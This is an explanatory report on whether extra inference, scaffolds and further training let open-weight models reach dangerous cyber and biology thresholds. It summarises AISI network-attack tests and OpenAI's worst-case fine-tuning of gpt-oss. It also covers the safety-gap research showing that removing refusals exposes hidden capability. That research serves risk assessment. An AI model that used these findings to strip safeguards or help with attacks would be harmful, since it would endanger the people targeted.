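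Extra reasoning helps with some tasks far more than others. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects it to help most with tasks where people also need to think methodically or spend a lot of time. If a model never learned a fact, more reasoning is unlikely to supply it, although a scaffold might let the model look it up. According to Epoch AI, RL has also enabled models to do some tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute. These include many of the tasks that METR, a non-profit evaluator, uses to measure how long a job AI agents can complete.

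### Many attempts, and the problem of choosing

A group can also give the model the same problem many times and hope that one attempt succeeds. By the formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, 100 attempts at a problem that the model gets right only 2 per cent of the time give

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.133 = 0.867

so at least one attempt succeeds about 87 per cent of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent.

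The group now has 100 answers, and about two of them are right. Unless someone or something can recognise those two, the group has to pick at random, and its chance of success is still 2 per cent.

Automatic tests can often pick out working code, but most other checkers make mistakes. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's attempts are right, and a checker accepts all of those but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. From 100 attempts it passes about two right answers and five wrong ones, so about 29 per cent of its shortlist is right. From 1,000 attempts it passes about 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, and the proportion is the same. The checker greatly raises the share of right answers, but once the shortlist reliably contains one, further attempts add almost nothing.

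*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), an analysis for Epoch AI, describes a plateau of this kind in results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for competitive programming. As AlphaCode generated more programs per problem, its score eventually levelled off when it had to choose ten to submit, but kept rising when a problem counted as solved if any of the programs worked.

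Majority voting, which keeps the most common answer, needs no checker. It works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time and its mistakes are spread over dozens of different answers, the right answer will almost always win a large vote. But if it is right 30 per cent of the time and makes the same mistake 45 per cent of the time, the mistake wins, and more attempts make that more certain. In the example with a 2 per cent success rate, any mistake the model makes 3 per cent of the time would probably beat the right answer.

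Voting also requires answers that a program can compare for a match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two pages of laboratory advice rarely agree word for word, and voting brought no gain in at least one test on biology tasks. Hacking is better suited to repeated attempts. Villalobos and Atkinson name it as one of the few important tasks where checking results might take few resources, provided that failed attempts do the attacker little harm.

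### Scaffolds that divide the work

With a scaffold, the group can check a long task at each step instead of only at the end. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes about 1 per cent of its attempts at a 20-step task, so the group would need about 50 full attempts for a 44 per cent chance of at least one success. If the scaffold can detect a failed step and retry it once, each step succeeds 96 per cent of the time, and a single run has the same 44 per cent chance of success. Not counting the checks, that run takes about a fifth more computing than one ordinary attempt.

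A good scaffold can therefore save much inference compute, but someone has to design it. Goemans and colleagues point to a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built in autumn 2025 around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The case shows that outsiders can build effective scaffolds, though a state-sponsored group has ample resources.

A better example of what one person can do comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid in at most two guesses. In February 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, announced that a system built by Johan Land, an independent researcher, had solved 72.9 per cent of a private set of puzzles at $38.99 per puzzle. The next best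 entry, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, had scored 54.2 per cent at $15.72 per puzzle.

The system described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some prompts present the grids as text, some present them as a picture, and others ask for a program that carries out the rule. If the first eight answers largely agree, the system skips the rest. GPT-5.2 then compares all the answers and the reasoning behind them in three separate calls, picking a first and second choice each time. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the two grids with the most points become the system's guesses.

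Land also ran the system on 120 public puzzles, where he could inspect every answer. Some puzzles have more than one test grid, so there were 167 grids to solve. For 144 of them (86 per cent), at least one of the collected answers was right, but the system solved only 128 (77 per cent). For 17 grids, it had a right answer but did not choose it. The judging step did recover seven right answers that majority voting would have missed. On one puzzle, the judges picked the single right answer even though 12 answers agreed on one wrong grid and eight on another.

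Land's figures imply that voting alone, without this judging, would have solved about 120 of the 167 grids. Most of the improvement over a single model therefore probably came from collecting varied answers, although Land presents the judging as central to his method. He also found that fixed reasoning templates and repeated revision made the answers more alike and lowered the score.

All three models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights and sell access. The result is evidence of how much one outsider can add to the best closed models, but it does not show that open-weight models could reach the same score. Land's code is public, so anyone could connect it to open-weight models, but weaker models would probably produce fewer right answers and judge them less well. The judging prompt alone is 30,000 to 80,000 tokens long, and Land considers a frontier model that can handle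 long texts a practical requirement. A group with a dangerous task might also be unable to use closed models, because their developers can refuse requests and close accounts.

The project was cheap by the standards of AI research. Land developed it over several months with help from AI tools, and a full run on the public puzzles cost about $2,400. But the official run cost about 20 times as much per puzzle as GPT-5.2 at its highest standard setting, which scored 52.9 per cent at $1.90 per puzzle. Failed calls to the models probably inflated the official cost, and Land's own run averaged $19.69 per puzzle. Models released after Land submitted his system in December 2025 have come closer to its score at a fraction of the cost.

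There is less evidence about open-weight models. Goemans and colleagues cite Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with about 4 billion weights. By their account, it matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini with the help of recursive self-aggregation, in which the model repeatedly combines its earlier attempts into new ones. They also cite DeepSeek's report that its open-weight V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using roughly twice as many tokens. Goemans and colleagues give no costs for either case. A weaker model can also match a stronger one on selected benchmarks and still be worse at most other work.

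### How much training can inference replace?

Researchers measure this trade-off by how many times more inference compute a developer needs to get the same performance from a model that used, for example, a tenth of the training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated this in 2023 for models at about GPT-4's level, using published results and their own experiments with Hex, a board game.

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Reduction in training compute |
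|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts or very particular skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The first row's exception for specific facts matters for biology, where a model may fail because it lacks specialist knowledge. Fine-tuning or a search tool could supply the missing knowledge more directly than extra reasoning could.

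Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in their largest estimates, because these come from extending a fitted curve over twice the range of their data and because extra attempts stopped helping on an easier set of maths problems. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs, cutting training compute tenfold took about 28 times more inference compute, and training could not be cut much further this way. Combining methods also usually gives less than the sum of their separate gains, especially when they work in similar ways.

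Newer models show a similar rate. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by training compute and compared the best in each group. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed about 1.6 million tokens to score 70 per cent, while those trained with around 10²⁵ needed about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, but the token counts give a factor of about 14. Both figures fall within the range in the first row of the table.

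The models in that comparison differ in design and release date, which could explain part of the result. The comparison may also understate what the smaller models can do, because a smaller model usually needs less computing per token.

The two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, since OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger one took about nine times as much training compute, and Ruiloba Portilla found that it scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools while talking to a customer, the smaller model gained more per token. In general, the larger model gained more from extra tokens on the harder tests. If dangerous tasks are among the hard ones, extra inference would help a group with a weak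 base model least on those tasks.

There is also a limit to how much training extra inference can replace. In every release period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, although newer models could generally use more tokens before that happened. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise estimates that in many cases training and inference can replace each other only over a range of a few factors of ten. Extra inference could plausibly make up for a base model having a tenth of the training compute that a task would otherwise require, a gap equivalent to about two years of falling training costs. It is much less likely to make up for a thousandfold shortfall, except perhaps where a program can check the answers.

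A group that can wait may need less inference compute. Epoch AI's February 2026 analysis estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score around 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell by only about two-thirds. Ruiloba Portilla finds a much faster median fall, by a factor of 73 a year on a general index of capability, but this drops to 27 when the results are averaged differently and one outlying group is removed.

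Epoch AI warns that standard tests may exaggerate the trend, because distilled models do unusually well on them and tend to be more brittle on other tasks. Its FrontierMath example also involves closed models, so a group restricted to open-weight models has to wait for comparable improvements in those models.

Inference can also be used to improve training. Ord describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by using its network thousands of times per move to search through possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of that search, and repeated the cycle. The final system had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. A group could try something similar with a language model by generating many solutions, keeping the ones that pass a check, and fine-tuning on them. But Ord's revised report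 later in 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that AI companies had not visibly made the full cycle work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla thinks cheaper inference has put the preconditions in place, but acknowledges that outsiders can't see whether any company is doing it.

### Larger budgets for cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that success rates on its cyber tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt, so each doubling of tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. For example, if going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds four points, going from 50 million to 100 million also adds about four. Steady improvement on hard tasks therefore takes exponentially more tokens. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to measure success rates precisely.

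AISI found that the latest models scored higher on its own cyber tasks when given budgets of more than 100 million tokens. On public tests of software engineering, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent. In a separate evaluation, AISI had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack simulated computer networks that lacked some of the defences of real ones. Its performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that newer models gained disproportionately from larger budgets, so tests with small budgets may especially understate the abilities of the best models.

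According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's February 2026 estimate of the length of cyber tasks that models could complete assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a third-party summary of AISI's work, puts the average cost of a 50-million-token run at about $10 and the maximum at $60. If those figures are right, almost any attacker could afford a single run with 20 times as many tokens as AISI's estimate assumed.

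Some of the demand for tokens comes from the size of tasks and has nothing to do with replacing training. AISI found that agents need more compute for tasks that take people longer. Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates this from true inference scaling. A model uses more tokens to write a large program than a small one, just as a person would need more hours, but that does not show that a weaker model could do the same job with more tokens.

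Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle for open-weight models. The larger gpt-oss model uses about 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token. At 2 FLOP per weight, 100 million tokens take about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one five-millionth of the model's estimated training compute. Long texts require some additional computing. It is more doubtful whether gpt-oss could keep making progress for that many tokens, and AISI's results for newer frontier models do not settle the question.

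### Does inference make open weights less dangerous?

Ord's 2025 essay turns the exchange rate into an argument about governance. He offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, 100 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 25 times more pretraining compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Regulations that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute would then miss some of the systems they are meant to cover.

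Ord accepts that many methods stop improving long before a 10,000-fold increase in run-time computing, and Ruiloba Portilla's data make Ord's example look less likely. But a smaller increase could still take a model past a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways to govern inference, describes an emerging view among researchers that limits on training compute remain useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own.

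Ord's conclusion about open-weight models is more reassuring. If the best performance requires a great deal of inference, someone who downloads the weights for free still has to pay most of the cost of using them. The weights would then be less valuable to all users, including dangerous ones.

This holds for a company with millions of customers but much less for a small group with a few tasks. Ord's own formula for the total computing that a model uses over its lifetime shows why. Leaving out constant factors, it is

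C ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, d the number of questions and I the number of tokens per answer. For a model of about GPT-4's size, Ord assumes 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, so use overtakes pretraining only after about 10 billion questions. A group that asks 1,000 questions and allows 100,000 tokens for each uses 10⁸ tokens, which is a hundred-thousandth of the number in pretraining. Even with answers 100 times the usual length, the free weights save this group almost the entire cost.

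In the revised report, Ord now expects inference scaling to reduce the risks of open-weight models only "somewhat", and adds that it could increase some kinds of misuse. Someone who wants strong performance on a few tasks, such as finding information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons, doesn't have to run a model at scale. If extra inference can improve models, more of them become good enough for that purpose.

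Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that base models still limit what inference and scaffolds can achieve, and they agree that most of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They reply that more people can become able to do something dangerous even if the frontier stays where it is, because the models available to everyone keep improving. For a fixed threshold, this point is more relevant than the objection.

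### From people to chips and money

Raising a token budget takes less expertise than running a training experiment, so a project that relies on inference can be limited more by chips and money than by skilled people. This could make the project easier to detect if the necessary chips were scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from May 2026, predicts that demand for tokens will outgrow supply if current trends continue, which would raise the price of frontier capabilities. The pressure would be greatest for agents that work with long texts.

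But the total supply is far larger than a small group would need. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts last year's growth in capacity for such work at 4.6 times, compared with 2.6 times for total computing capacity. A shortage would mainly constrain companies that want to offer expensive reasoning to everyone, since a group with one task could pay more for the few chips it needs.

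Those chips are also harder to find than a training cluster. Ord points out that training benefits from having the hardware in one data centre, whereas inference can run in many places. A hundred attempts at the same problem can run on unconnected machines until somebody compares the answers.

According to Ord, when a method stops improving, getting past the plateau takes substantial research by AI scientists and engineers, and a group that merely bought 100,000 times more inference for a GPT-4-level model might waste most of it. But the group doesn't have to do that research itself. Land published his code, his prompts and a long account of what had failed, which other people can use without repeating his months of experiments.

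## How close are open-weight models to dangerous thresholds, before and after further training?

A group that relies on further training or extra inference only has to close the gap between the best open-weight model and the capability threshold. As of late 2026, most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI (the Kimi series), Z.ai (the GLM series) and DeepSeek. The strongest closed models come from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

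Evaluators usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. Recent estimates range from four to seven months. To judge whether a group is near a dangerous threshold, we also need to know which closed models have crossed it and how much capability the group could add to an open-weight model through further training.

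### How long is the lag?

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

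Epoch AI's way of measuring the lag is lenient. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times on resampled data, and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If it had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

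Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how much the estimated lag depends on the rule for comparing scores. It came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), which scored 153.5. On scores alone, it was at least five months behind. But its uncertainty range overlaps heavily with Gemini 3 Pro's, so the lenient rule can count the two as level.

Epoch AI thinks both versions may understate the true gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones, and the index includes only models with enough public results.

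AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports direct tests of the cybersecurity capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience, though only eight were that hard. AISI also tested whether the models could plan and carry out long attacks on simulated networks without help.

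| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | more than 7 months |

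AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills seems to have narrowed. A later estimate gives less reason to think that it is still narrowing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, and that it matches the scores the best closed models reached six to seven months earlier. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened.

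### Following one result from a closed model to an open one

One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, can be used to test estimates of how far open-weight models lag. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, a result AISI announced in April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, the first one would complete it between August and November 2026.

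Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Moonshot has since published the weights, as TechInformed confirms.

However, Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best closed models. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of their ten runs. Kimi K3's one success in ten runs is also weak evidence, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the true rate is 10 per cent, a group that makes ten attempts has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, but in a real network the failed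 attempts might alert the defenders.

In the same evaluation, Kimi K3 remained far behind the leading American models on ExploitBench. This test measures how far a model can get towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, while The Decoder gives an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

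The same open-weight model, tested in the same month, lagged the frontier by less than predicted on one measure but was well behind it on another. If an open model matches a closed one after two months on one skill and after fourteen on another, the average lag of eight months is wrong for both. The lag also depends on whether a group needs to succeed once or reliably. AISI warns that its estimate cannot predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

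Newer open-weight models have since come closer on exploits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench. It beat both on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known vulnerabilities, with 84.5 per cent. Z.ai has an interest in good scores, but Epoch AI has tested the model independently.

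Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw it repairs. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The experiments ran offline, and the model worked without human input. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain that such attacks used to require much time and expertise, or special access to frontier models. Epoch AI could not reproduce the result on Chrome, though Bogaart and colleagues think better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

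Another test from November found a small gap between an open-weight model and a restricted one. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, built two simulated company networks and had several models try to break into them. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to approved users met about 81 per cent of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. The gap was larger in the harder scenario, where the model had to move from one company's network into another's. There GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. A DeepSeek attempt cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol.

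Meanwhile, the leading closed models have improved. AISI built a harder test network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. By December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. No people were defending the network, AISI had switched off some Windows protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended.

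OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. The history of The Last Ones suggests that this estimate is rough. By then, an open-weight model might have solved Zero Energy once but still be far from solving it every time.

### Which thresholds have closed models crossed?

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones helps in judging danger only if it is measured from when a closed model reached a dangerous threshold. OpenAI's classifications give three such dates. In July 2025, the company began treating ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the model's system card. In September 2026, *Path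 to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

In OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. To be Critical, a model must be able to attack many well-defended systems without human help. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without having shown that it met the definition.

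On AISI's short cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first High cyber model, had come out about four months earlier. This doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 meets the definition of High, since on long attacks it matched only an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

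But two stronger models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, have appeared since then. Without further training, the best open-weight models are probably at or near the level in cybersecurity that led OpenAI to apply its High safeguards. They remain well short of the models that OpenAI classes as Critical.

The companies' safeguards would do little to stop a group from using these abilities. AISI found that GLM-5.2's and DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards hardly interfered with its tests, and UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's did not stop the model from attempting attacks.

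Biology is harder to judge. Adding Epoch AI's lag of four to six months to ChatGPT Agent's release in July 2025 would put an open-weight equivalent between November 2025 and January 2026. But the lag comes from a general index, and Kimi K3's results show how far a single skill can differ from the average. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its cyber tests. The most detailed public evidence on biology comes from an experiment on an older model, in which OpenAI also measured the effect of further training.

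### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They acted as the adversary already described, who has a seven-figure computing budget and can collect specialist training data but cannot build such a model from scratch. Most earlier developers had only measured how often an open-weight model refused dangerous requests, which shows little about what it could do after someone modified it.

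Wallace and colleagues used additional RL to stop gpt-oss from refusing, then trained separate versions for the two subjects. They compared the results with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High in both subjects. In biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse. This makes o3 a demanding benchmark, because users of the public version would have met refusals.

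The company's four biology tests mostly use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | gpt-oss after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% | one point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | 54% | below o3 and the experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
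| Gryphon Free Response | long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | above the experts, below o3, about level with the other open-weight models |
| TroubleshootingBench | diagnosing faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | set by 12 biologists with PhDs | below o3, clearly above the other open-weight models |

Part of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing to answer. The released model scored zero on the Gryphon test because it would not answer. After further training it scored above the expert score of 20 per cent, but it already had some of the knowledge before that training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the model's use of a web browser. Majority voting on the Tacit Knowledge questions brought no further gain.

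gpt-oss did a little better in outside tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the trained model on four sets of questions about laboratory work and dangerous pathogens. On average it did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Depending on the tests, then, the trained model was either slightly worse than o3 or about level with it.

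In cybersecurity, training made little difference. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They then tested it on a separate, professional-level set. Its score on that set rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

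The model failed mainly because it managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools, missed useful hints and abandoned promising approaches, with gaps in security knowledge playing little part. It had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its results. A browser didn't help much. The model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and what it found helped with the task in only 4 per cent.

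Wallace and colleagues also got small gains by fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger OpenAI model, and by building a scaffold in which gpt-oss proposed several next actions and chose the best. No method added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss level with o3. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set at least once. An attacker working offline on copies of software might make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

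Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount to the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models, without significantly advancing the frontier. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

### How far does that result carry over to 2026?

The gains in cybersecurity were small partly because OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive RL on many kinds of task before release, so the model already had the easy improvements. A model that had only been pretrained would probably have gained more from the same effort. But many current open-weight models have also had heavy RL, so the same limit probably applies to them. According to Axios, Chinese companies are fine-tuning their own open-weight models to be better at such tasks.

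Wallace and colleagues did not give any rival open-weight model the further training they gave gpt-oss. That suits OpenAI's question of how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what was already available, because if the rivals would also have improved, the release added even less. But an inspector has to worry about the most dangerous open-weight model that anyone could make, and the experiment trained only one candidate. Rivals roughly matched the trained gpt-oss on two of the four biology tests without any further training, so one of them might have surpassed it with the same training.

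A determined group might also do better than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their scaffolds simple, and that combining several models or adding specialised software could raise performance. But they had OpenAI's RL methods and staff, which few outsiders could match in 2025. Their result is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a very skilled group could have achieved with modest preparation.

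The largest change since 2025 is in the base models. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, o3 scores 147.3, and Kimi K2.6, released less than nine months after gpt-oss, scores 151.6. A group that started from Kimi K2.6 would begin with a model above o3 in general ability. Even after further training, gpt-oss failed to match o3.

This matters particularly for cybersecurity, where gpt-oss failed because it planned poorly and used tools clumsily. Planning and tool use are general skills, and the companies that publish open-weight models have strong commercial reasons to improve them. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's five test networks without hints. Eleven months later, Kimi K3 completed a different test network, The Last Ones. The results aren't exactly comparable, but a small group has received for free an improvement that OpenAI's specialised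 training could not produce.

The newer models are harder to use because they are larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. At half a byte each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so storing them alone would require the memory of 18 H100s. A group can rent that many chips, but it can't run the model on an office computer, and training it further would take considerably more hardware.

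In biology, the trained gpt-oss was close to o3, which was below OpenAI's High threshold. A newer base model with similar training could plausibly pass the tests that led OpenAI to treat ChatGPT Agent as High, but a general index cannot show that it would. AISI did not specially optimise the open-weight models in its July evaluation, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. Training and testing Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 much as OpenAI did gpt-oss would be far more informative than any estimate of the lag.

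Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could together bring open-weight models to High or Critical, even if each adds only a little to what is already available. The added risk can look small in each release decision, but comparing models against a fixed threshold shows the accumulated change.

### Refusals conceal more in larger models

The Gryphon result, zero before training and above the experts afterwards, is an example of what Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call the safety gap. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, they define it as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. They tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, on questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights.

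Removing refusals exposed more dangerous capability in larger models. A small model has little dangerous knowledge, so removing its refusals changes little. A larger model knows more, so if it refuses just as often, its refusals hide more of its ability. A developer that reports only how the released version behaves will therefore understate the danger by more with each larger model.

Both model families date from 2024. Removing refusals reveals ability that a model already has but adds none, so the safety gap is the least that a group could gain by modifying a model. The gap was small for the 2026 models that AISI tested on cyber tasks because they rarely refused, so their published cyber scores already include most of the ability that refusals could have hidden.

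### Can developers leave the dangerous knowledge out?

If a refusal is easy to undo, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from EleutherAI, AISI, Oxford and other institutions, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the subject and no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

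The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Models with earlier safeguards withstood less than a tenth as much, and many failed within a few dozen steps. For a small group, restoring the knowledge could therefore require a serious training project rather than a cheap change.

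But the test was small compared with the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed. By the formula 6 × N × T, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in well under a day. An adversary with a million dollars could afford tens of thousands of times as much compute. The result shows that filtering withstands a small amount of further training, but not whether it would withstand a large amount or how well it works on models hundreds of times bigger.

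The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. This is a substantial weakness, because browsing was one of the main sources of improvement in OpenAI's biology experiment. Filtering helps most when the information is hard to find elsewhere.

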